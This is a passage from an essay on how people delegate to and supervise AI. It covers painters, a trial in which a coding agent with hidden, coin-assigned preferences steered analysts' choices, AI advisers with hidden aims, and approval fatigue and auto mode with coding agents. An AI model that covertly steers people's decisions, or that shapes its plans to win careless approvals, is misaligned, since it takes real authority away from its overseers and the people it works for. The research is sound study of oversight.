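The AI's pictures also improved during these years, so the interviews give some evidence of what artists do when they can no longer complain about quality. By 2023, several painters admitted that AI images had become attractive or hard to distinguish from human work, and some of them were soon delegating more. Commercial pressure was growing at the same time, so we can't tell from the interviews how much of the change was due to quality. But believing that AI art was bad did little to keep artists from delegating in the long run, while they remained concerned about authorship and copyright throughout.

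By 2025, some painters were again doing part of the work themselves. P14, a hobbyist, draws every sketch by hand, lets AI fill in the base colours, then corrects the picture and finishes it by hand. P6, a professional, accepts help with backgrounds and rough layouts but never with a character's face. Letting AI design the face would feel like "just approving someone else's work instead of drawing".

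P6's resistance is more selective than refusing AI altogether. She gives up decisions that matter less to her and keeps the one she thinks makes the picture hers, much as Maya let her agent choose dinner but hesitated over her medication. This selectivity may also explain why students react differently to AI. In *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026), students interviewed during a semester of workshops often mentioned a loss of ownership when AI produced their design materials. But *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), a survey at the Politecnico di Milano, found no significant correlation between the activities students used AI for and a sense of lost creativity or ownership. The Milan students used it mostly to find information, understand topics and write, tasks they may not have considered central to their craft.

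Other painters had not found a comfortable way to divide the work with AI. P2 had gone from one concept drawing a week to three or four a day for about the same money, and clients had begun asking for more revisions because the work was fast. Five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 reported shrinking pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. P4, a design student, had called AI images "visual gibberish" in 2022. Three years later P4 was no longer angry, but couldn't say what a human artist still had to contribute. P4 may have felt defeated, as people sometimes do after resistance fails, or may simply have changed his mind about what AI could do.

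The sample is small, and the researchers relied on painters' own accounts of how they work. Asking painters every year where AI should stop may also encourage them to draw a line they would otherwise never have thought about. Still, these interviews are better evidence than the comic authors' plans, because the painters had worked with clients, colleagues and improving software.

Some designers have much less room to set such limits. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at an advertising company that had used an AI scoring system for more than four years. The software predicts how well an advertisement will perform, and the designers revise their work in response. They found it efficient, but its scores sometimes conflicted with their judgment. These designers still draw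 the advertisements, but they no longer fully decide which version is good. Unlike P6, who set the boundary for faces, they can't set it themselves because the company has made the scores part of the job.

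## Analysts whose AI agent had a hidden preference

The advertising designers knew that the software was rating their work because it gave them a score. A preference is harder to spot when it is part of a helpful conversation about how to do the job. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe a randomised trial of this kind of influence at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave 50 data analysts an AI agent and flipped a coin to decide which options it would favour, without telling the analysts. They then looked at which options ended up in the analysis.

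None of the studies of artists used anything like the coin flip to set the AI's preference. A comic author who keeps ChatGPT's plot may have wanted a plot like that anyway, so her agreement doesn't show that ChatGPT influenced her. When a coin picks the agent's side, analysts should agree with it about half the time by chance, and any agreement well beyond that must come from the agent's influence.

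The analysts were also in a good position to keep control. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. These analysts didn't have to accept any of the agent's suggestions, and they could overrule it by typing a sentence.

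### Four choices on the way to a recommendation

The analysts worked for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for a voluntary advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to extend it to all farms or stop it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

Each analyst had to make four decisions to produce an estimate. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) describes the two options for each decision. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports how often analysts chose the option their agent favoured.

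| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who went with the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | All farms equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

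A competent analyst could defend either option in every row, but the choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's threshold. In an invented example, farms with an adviser harvest 6% more per hectare but spend 5% more to do it. The service passes the board's test if productivity means yield per hectare, but fails if it means yield per unit of cost, which rises by only about 1%.

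The choice of comparison method is more technical. With adjusted levels, the analyst compares the productivity of enrolled and other farms and corrects for recorded differences, such as size. This doesn't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how keen the farmer is. Difference-in-differences takes the change in productivity among enrolled farms after they joined and subtracts the change among the others over the same period. This removes lasting differences between the two groups, but assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the service. The other two decisions depend partly on what the board cares about. For example, the analyst can weight farms by production to describe the cooperative's total output, or equally to describe the average farm.

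The final decision was what to recommend. The agent leaned towards either rolling out the service or discontinuing it, but analysts could also propose a compromise, such as a one-year trial.

Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had hidden instructions to treat its assigned option as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached the relevant point, and make the strongest case the data would support. The instructions also forbade it to lie, invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its mind if the evidence clearly went against it.

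All the participants passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But they were new to farming, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in data analysis.

### How often the analysts followed the coin

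Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered a slightly different measure in advance, the flip rate. If the two options are A and B, the flip rate $F$ is the difference between how often analysts chose A when the agent favoured A and how often they chose A when it favoured B:

$$F = P(A \mid \text{lean to } A) - P(A \mid \text{lean to } B)$$

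Averaged over the four decisions, $F$ was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. The coin makes the two leans equally likely, so the percentage of choices that match the lean follows directly:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{lean to } A) + \bigl(100 - P(A \mid \text{lean to } B)\bigr)}{2} = \frac{100 + F}{2} = \frac{100 + 72}{2} = 86$$

The 72% figure is the better measure of how much the agent changed people's choices. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of the agent's preference, the coin flip that set that preference decided about 72% of choices. The other 28% would have been the same under either preference, and half of those matched it by luck. The headline in 新智元 said AI controlled the key decisions of 86% of top experts, but the 86% is a share of decisions, not experts, and it includes the lucky matches.

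Many of the analysts probably had no view to give up. In 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. A person who hasn't yet thought about how to weight farms is likely to weight them equally after hearing a good argument for it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who adjusted a model's predictions also stayed close to the first number they saw.

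But having a view only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent did. When the agent disagreed, 60% switched to its view, compared with 6% who changed their minds when it agreed. The registered estimate of the difference is 53 percentage points. Although the sample is small, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

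新智元 retells an example that Tamkin gave on social media. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before giving it to Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two of the plan's decisions because the coin flip had assigned it the opposite preference on those two. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

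IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the agent. With 50 people, the trial could detect only a large difference between, say, beginners and veterans, so a moderate benefit from experience remains possible.

Experts did behave differently in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which 20 professionals used the same agent for the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less of it. This is compatible with the Greenfields result. Expertise helps people recognise invalid solutions, but the Greenfields agent was recommending valid ones, so an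 expert checking for mistakes would have found none.

### How the preference reached the recommendation

The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had less effect. When the agent favoured rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. After adjustment, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). They also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate, and found an effect of 23 points (p = 0.110). Neither result establishes an effect, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

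The analysts were still free to choose their recommendation, but the technical choices on which they had given way left them little to decide. The four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations that came down on one side or the other, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time an analyst wrote the recommendation, she had an estimate and the board's threshold of 3 to 4%, and she usually only had to compare them.

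Ines could end up in the same position. Her assistant might let her choose which of two clients to see on Thursday after it has already blocked off Friday and decided how long each meeting lasts and which requests reach her.

The 82% figure is less certain than the 86%. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and four leans can combine in 16 ways, so with at most 50 recommendations to predict, some of the fit could be luck. Researchers register their analysis plan so that they can't choose whichever method gives the best result, but in this trial they registered it after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration hardly affects an estimate as large as 72 points, but it is a reason to treat the borderline results cautiously.

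However, the trial may understate how far an agent with a single goal could shift a recommendation. Because each decision had its own coin flip, most analysts had an agent with some preferences that raised the estimate and others that lowered it. An agent with a preference for expanding the service could favour whichever option gave the higher estimate at all four steps, without ever mentioning the recommendation. A reviewer who checked the code and the arithmetic would find them correct. Turner, a data scientist, worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

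### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They couldn't look back at their conversations with the agent, but they recalled most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. On a separate question, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who called it mostly or entirely their own. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's position had been fixed in advance.

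The experts may have noticed the agent's influence, although several news reports take these answers to mean they did not. People explaining why they chose a method normally give a reason and leave out where they heard of it. An analyst who learned about difference-in-differences from a lecturer, for example, would not name the lecturer. When the experts were asked about whose recommendation it was, nearly half gave the agent at least equal credit.

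A better question would have been "How likely is it that you would have made the same choice if the agent had argued for the other option?" The trial shows that, for most decisions, this was not very likely. If most analysts had answered "very likely", that would be direct evidence that they did not know how much the agent had influenced them.

The explanations show that the record can omit the agent's influence even when the analyst is half aware of it. A board member who read them would see sensible reasons from a qualified person, and no sign that the same person would probably have defended the opposite choice if a coin had landed differently.

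The analysts also rated their confidence in the recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73. Someone can be sure of a result and still dislike how she reached it, as some of the comic authors did. But if following the agent had left analysts feeling that the analysis wasn't theirs, that feeling would probably have lowered their confidence.

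### Persuasion and deference

An analyst may use yield per hectare because she has weighed the agent's argument and now believes this is the better measure. Or she may be deferring to the agent's recommendation, perhaps without having an opinion on the matter. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open how much persuasion and how much deference they observed.

The repeated arguments suggest persuasion, since people usually remember reasons they found convincing, but analysts who had simply gone along would naturally have repeated them too, because the questionnaire asked for reasons and they had heard no others. The conversations contain better evidence of deference. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The analyst with the 40-minute plan had a position but dropped it in a single line, which could be either persuasion or deference.

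An analyst who was persuaded still used her own judgment, but even a careful one usually heard only one side, because the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. If the coin flip that set the agent's preference had gone the other way, she would have heard an honest, well-argued case for the opposite choice, and the results suggest that she would usually have accepted it. A coin could therefore have settled the outcome even though each analyst responded reasonably to the arguments she heard.

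An experiment could distinguish persuasion from deference by giving some analysts an agent that states its preference without reasons. If they followed it nearly as often as analysts who were given reasons, deference would explain most of the result. Researchers could also bring analysts back a month later to do a similar job without AI. Those the agent had persuaded should still use its methods, while those who had only deferred should return to the methods analysts normally choose.

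Some deference would be understandable, given how much the agent seems to have helped. The researchers recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI. 新智元 reports that these 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used the agent. Six of the 11 made a serious error of method or coding, compared with three of the 50. Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap in errors, but people who turn down an agent may differ in other ways from those who accept one.

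Even if the agent did prevent those errors, its preferences may not have helped, since it could have written the code just as well for whichever measure the analyst wanted. The danger is that an analyst who sees it write clean code quickly will assume it is equally good at choosing measures, much as the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their impressions of an AI from one task to another.

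### Explaining a choice one did not make

Psychologists had shown long before AI agents that people can give sincere reasons for a choice without knowing what produced it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

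People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to about a quarter. In the other trials, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

Unlike the people with the photographs, the Greenfields analysts had made the choices they described, remembered them, and gave reasons they had heard at the time. But in both cases, a fluent and sincere explanation reveals little about why the person ended up with that option. Asking analysts to write down their reasons is therefore a weak check on who made the decision, though it may be useful for other purposes.

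The coin's influence was also harder to detect than a swapped photograph. Someone holding the wrong photograph can see that it is wrong, but an analyst would have had to know what the agent would have said if the coin had landed on the other side. However, people choosing between two strangers' faces have little at stake and may barely look, whereas the analysts spent an hour on work in their own profession.

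In later research, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again and found that they were now more likely to choose the face they had wrongly believed they chose the first time. If professional choices work the same way, an analyst who has defended weighting farms equally may weight them equally again in her next project. The agent's influence would then outlast the conversation, and she would sincerely remember choosing the method herself.

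### When the agent's answer can be wrong

Most research on reliance on AI, like the older experiments with pilots and false fire alarms, uses tasks with a correct answer, so researchers can count how often people follow bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave did this with reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

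In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who used the assistant were also more confident, even though it sometimes misled them. Shaw and Nave call this pattern, in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own, cognitive surrender.

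In one respect, these participants gave up more than the analysts did, because a minute of arithmetic would have exposed the wrong answers. "Surrender" therefore describes the puzzles better than it describes Greenfields, where scrutiny would have shown that the agent's option was reasonable. Shaw and Nave also found that paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. But the analysts can't get this kind of feedback, because no later result will show that weighting farms equally was a mistake. They therefore have no natural way to learn that they are following the agent too readily.

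Other researchers have tested advice that was plainly against people's interests. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and some of those also used established influence tactics.

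The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two that were steering them, so a minority may have sensed that something was off. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% called one of the two steering advisers helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral adviser. People seem slow to object even when advice harms them, and analysts whose agent was honest, competent and arguing for something reasonable had much less to alert them.

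### Who had real authority

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits the trial well. The analysts had formal authority over every decision, but a coin toss largely determined the first four. The management scholar Nicolai Foss made this connection in a November 2026 essay, which Heil (2026) summarises in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Foss argues that an AI agent "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that ..."

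When a decision came up, the agent influenced it by offering a prepared opinion, with reasons, before the analyst had worked out a view. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains influence by knowing something his superior doesn't, but these analysts had the same data as the agent and the training to judge it.

Foss says real oversight requires the expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable, the independence to consider alternatives to the AI's framing, and effective authority, which includes having enough time and no pressure to approve. He thinks the trial mainly concerns independence, which seems right because the analysts had expertise and nothing in the set-up pressed them to agree with the agent. But a reviewer who has already adopted the agent's assumptions can check the rest of the work carefully and still provide little independent scrutiny.

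Foss also warns against assuming that experts defer this often in general. The trial covered a single task with invented data and no real consequences, and the hidden instructions were written to strengthen the agent's preferences. He adds that deference can be good when an AI suggests better assumptions than people's own.

### The preferences of an ordinary agent

The hidden instructions are the most obvious reason to doubt that the result applies to everyday work, since few people use an agent that someone has told to favor certain options. But an agent without such instructions still has to make choices. In supplementary simulations, Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the Greenfields task 123 times with an unmodified agent, which made the same combination of choices in 91% of the runs. Choosing at random between two options for each of five decisions would produce any particular combination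 about 3% of the time.

The ordinary agent has consistent preferences, but the simulations don't show how hard it would press them on a person. It might mention both options and ask, or it might build the analysis around its usual choices without saying there was anything to decide. In the second case, the analyst could hardly object, because she wouldn't know about the decision. The trial measured how people respond to an agent that argues openly for an option. To study normal use, researchers would need to give a randomly chosen group the unmodified agent and compare their choices with those of analysts working alone.

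Assigning the agents' preferences by coin flip also made their influence look more harmless than it might be elsewhere. Half of the analysts had an agent that favoured yield per hectare and half had one that favoured yield per unit of cost, so the effects roughly cancelled out across the group. Unmodified agents would push nearly all the analysts in the same direction. Foss imagines three departments that recommend the same investment after using the same AI system. Their agreement may come from one set of assumptions that all three accepted, even though it looks like three independent judgments.

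Analysts working without AI can also be biased. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. A reanalysis of that project found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason why their results differed. When two AI coding agents were given an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, their average estimates barely changed. One agent's average went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Some of the judgment that experts lose to an agent may therefore be bias that we would want to remove.

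The human teams, however, disagreed publicly, so anyone who compared their results could see that the answer depended on who had done the analysis, and could ask why. If every team had used the same agent and accepted its usual choices, their results would have agreed closely, and readers would have had less reason to suspect that the answer depended on analytical choices.

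## Programmers supervising coding agents

Coding agents commonly ask for approval before they act, which is one way to keep them from making decisions unnoticed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company originally set Claude Code to request approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Requiring approval gives the programmer formal authority over every step, and the company can count how often she uses it.

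### What a good answer requires

A request shows the action the agent would take. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. She often can't judge a command from its text alone. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which is harmless if she has just saved her work but otherwise destroys whatever she has done since. Sending code to an online repository is routine if only her team can see the repository, but it leaks the code if the repository is public. To answer well, she has to know the state of the project, where the command will take effect and whether she could undo it.

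Before a larger task, the agent can also present a plan. Suppose Owen asks an agent to let customers of an online shop cancel their orders. The plan has nine steps, and the fourth deletes each cancelled order from the database. Owen approves the plan without reading it. He then gets a string of requests to edit files and run tests, all of which make sense given the plan. A year later an accountant asks how many orders customers have cancelled, and nobody can tell her. Owen never decided to discard the record of cancellations, though he approved every step that led to it. By then the refund emails and stock reports rely on the deletion, so he would have to rewrite them if he wanted to keep cancelled orders. The Greenfields analysts were in a similar position when they reached their recommendation, because earlier choices had left them little to decide.

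Programmers seem to take plans more seriously than commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The figures don't show how many of the other 61% of plans went through unread. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The developers also assumed that code was correct if it passed unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts. Owen's code could pass all its tests and still delete the orders, because the plan specified the deletion.

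### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). A programmer must watch the agent for mistakes, but it produces more than she can read. She develops approval fatigue, receiving so many requests that she stops reading them closely. As she does less of the work herself, she loses track of the code and eventually loses the skill to judge it. Developers may then train later agents on her careless approvals, and those agents would learn to write plans that people approve easily. Bainbridge had made most of this argument about industrial plants, but the step about training is new.

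The strongest evidence is for approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But most requests are probably safe, so users who read each one carefully might approve nearly as many.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used a coding agent in a practice environment. During each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. About 17% caught it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, but it is consistent with approval fatigue.

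Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, however, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may not have understood it, or may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. Someone guarding her own company's database would probably do better, but she would have to do far better for approval requests to offer much protection.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

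To address this, Anthropic handed most of these decisions to another AI system. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have run in "auto mode" by default. An automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human check would have helped very little.

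Anthropic commissioned the experiment and benefits commercially when its agent runs longer without stopping. It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the two groups of users may have been doing different work. But the gap in the experiment is so large that the old approval requests would be hard to defend as a safety measure for ordinary users.

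Auto mode doesn't address Owen's problem. It checks for dangerous actions, but whether a shop should keep its cancelled orders depends on what the business needs. Programmers who no longer have to answer dozens of requests a day might use the time to read plans properly, or to run more agents.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision of Claude Code changed with experience, while manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

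Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Automatic approvals and interruptions can both rise because reviewing each step and interrupting are two ways to correct the agent. A user who reviews each step can refuse it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she stops approving steps individually, interrupting is her main way to intervene while the agent works. Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor actively and step in when it matters, which would make this a better form of oversight.

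That may be right, but the researchers also mention less flattering explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is supervising. New users started with manual approval, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

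The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns, but they still let 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. In another 7% of interruptions, users took back a small part of the work because they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code.

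These figures suggest that experienced users haven't stopped supervising. To find out whether they supervise better than new users, researchers would need to measure what share of serious mistakes each group catches. They could plant the same mistakes in both groups' work, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and see who stops the agent in time.

### Six hours of agent work for each human hour

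Anthropic's staff hand more of their work to agents than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

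Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80% of session delays come from agents waiting for a person. Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what the agents are doing. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that their paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. The omission matters because an agent waiting for an answer has at least not gone ahead without one, and a company that treats all waiting as waste will be tempted to remove the questions.

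The next step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that programmers with too much to read lose track of the code. The evidence for this is mostly programmers' own accounts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In it, one employee says of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This employee noticed the loss only when something failed.

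The same report says that over a year, staff have corrected the agent or taken over from it less and less often. Better code or less attentive staff could explain the decline, and Anthropic's figures for successful sessions don't fully separate the two. A Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and one of its criteria is that the agent didn't need correcting. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor the model noticed could therefore count as a success.

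Design decisions have also shifted toward AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They consistently said they kept high-level design for themselves, but many called the boundary a "moving target". Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of the staff's Claude Code use. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes he mostly knew, and finally for his daily commute, where he now takes whatever route it suggests. He drifted much as Ines did, except that he had noticed it and didn't seem to mind.

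### Learning a library with and without AI

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for fading skill comes from other fields, such as medicine and essay writing. The best experiment on programmers is about learning new skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before, though more than half had coded for at least seven years.

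Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half could also consult a chat assistant, which would write the entire solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic reports averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

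The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck and working out why. If so, programmers with AI got less of the practice that would have helped them recognise the assistant's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of them by how they had used it:

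| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
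| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked questions to understand the code did about as well as those without AI, or better, even if the AI wrote their code. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so perhaps keener learners both asked more questions and remembered more. The slowest group scored lowest, so spending more time on the task did not guarantee learning.

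The programmers had some idea of what had happened. Those with AI rated their own learning lower, and some commented afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said so after the quiz, which may have revealed the gaps, and at work they would have had two working programs without taking a quiz.

A one-hour session is weak evidence of what happens over a career, and somebody who will never use Trio again has lost almost nothing. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents, which require less participation than a chat assistant, and this is plausible, but they didn't test it.

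Other research suggests that the way people use AI matters. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once the researchers removed it, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while only one of them is acquiring the skill. An employer who looks only at the finished code couldn't tell them apart. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. So nobody has yet established that AI is eroding skills across the profession.

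### Approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues end their argument with an inference, which they call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users complete tasks or express disapproval. If a tired programmer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, her approval looks the same in the data as one given after careful review. Training on such approvals would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next programmer less likely to look closely.

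Each part of this is reasonable, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust overly agreeable models. But they cite no case where approvals of a coding agent's work had this effect. They suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Developers could also compare approvals with an independent measure of how carefully people reviewed the work, and give less weight to careless approvals.

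### Developers who would not work without AI

Some of the clearest resistance from programmers has been to losing access to AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It started a larger experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each.

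This time many developers didn't want to risk being told to work by hand. METR (2026) reports that more of them declined to take part, and that 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI.

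This undermined the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If she submits only the other five, the experiment will show no benefit from AI. METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

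The refusals don't show that these developers had become unable to work without AI. METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no, and few people would choose to spend 20 hours on a two-hour job. Something similar happened in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, where 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They were paid online workers, who may just have wanted to finish quickly.

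These developers knew they were free to use AI, so losing that freedom could provoke reactance. The decisions an agent makes for them are harder to see, so they are more likely to resist a ban on the agent than the agent itself.

Their reluctance also makes any loss of skill harder to measure. Casner and colleagues could test pilots by switching off the automation in a simulator, but researchers can't compare programmers with and without AI if the heaviest users don't take part. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. In a separate note, METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 records of its own staff's work with Claude Code. Such records can help researchers estimate how much time an agent saves, but not what the person could still do without it.

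### Cutting back on purpose

A few programmers limit their use of AI. One Anthropic engineer told the company's researchers that he occasionally solves a problem himself even when he knows Claude could do it, because it "helps me keep myself sharp". Another uses Claude only in ways that let him fully understand what it is doing, and a third is less likely to use it on tasks that excite him. Others see no need for limits, including one who said that his skills were certainly atrophying but could come back if he ever needed them.

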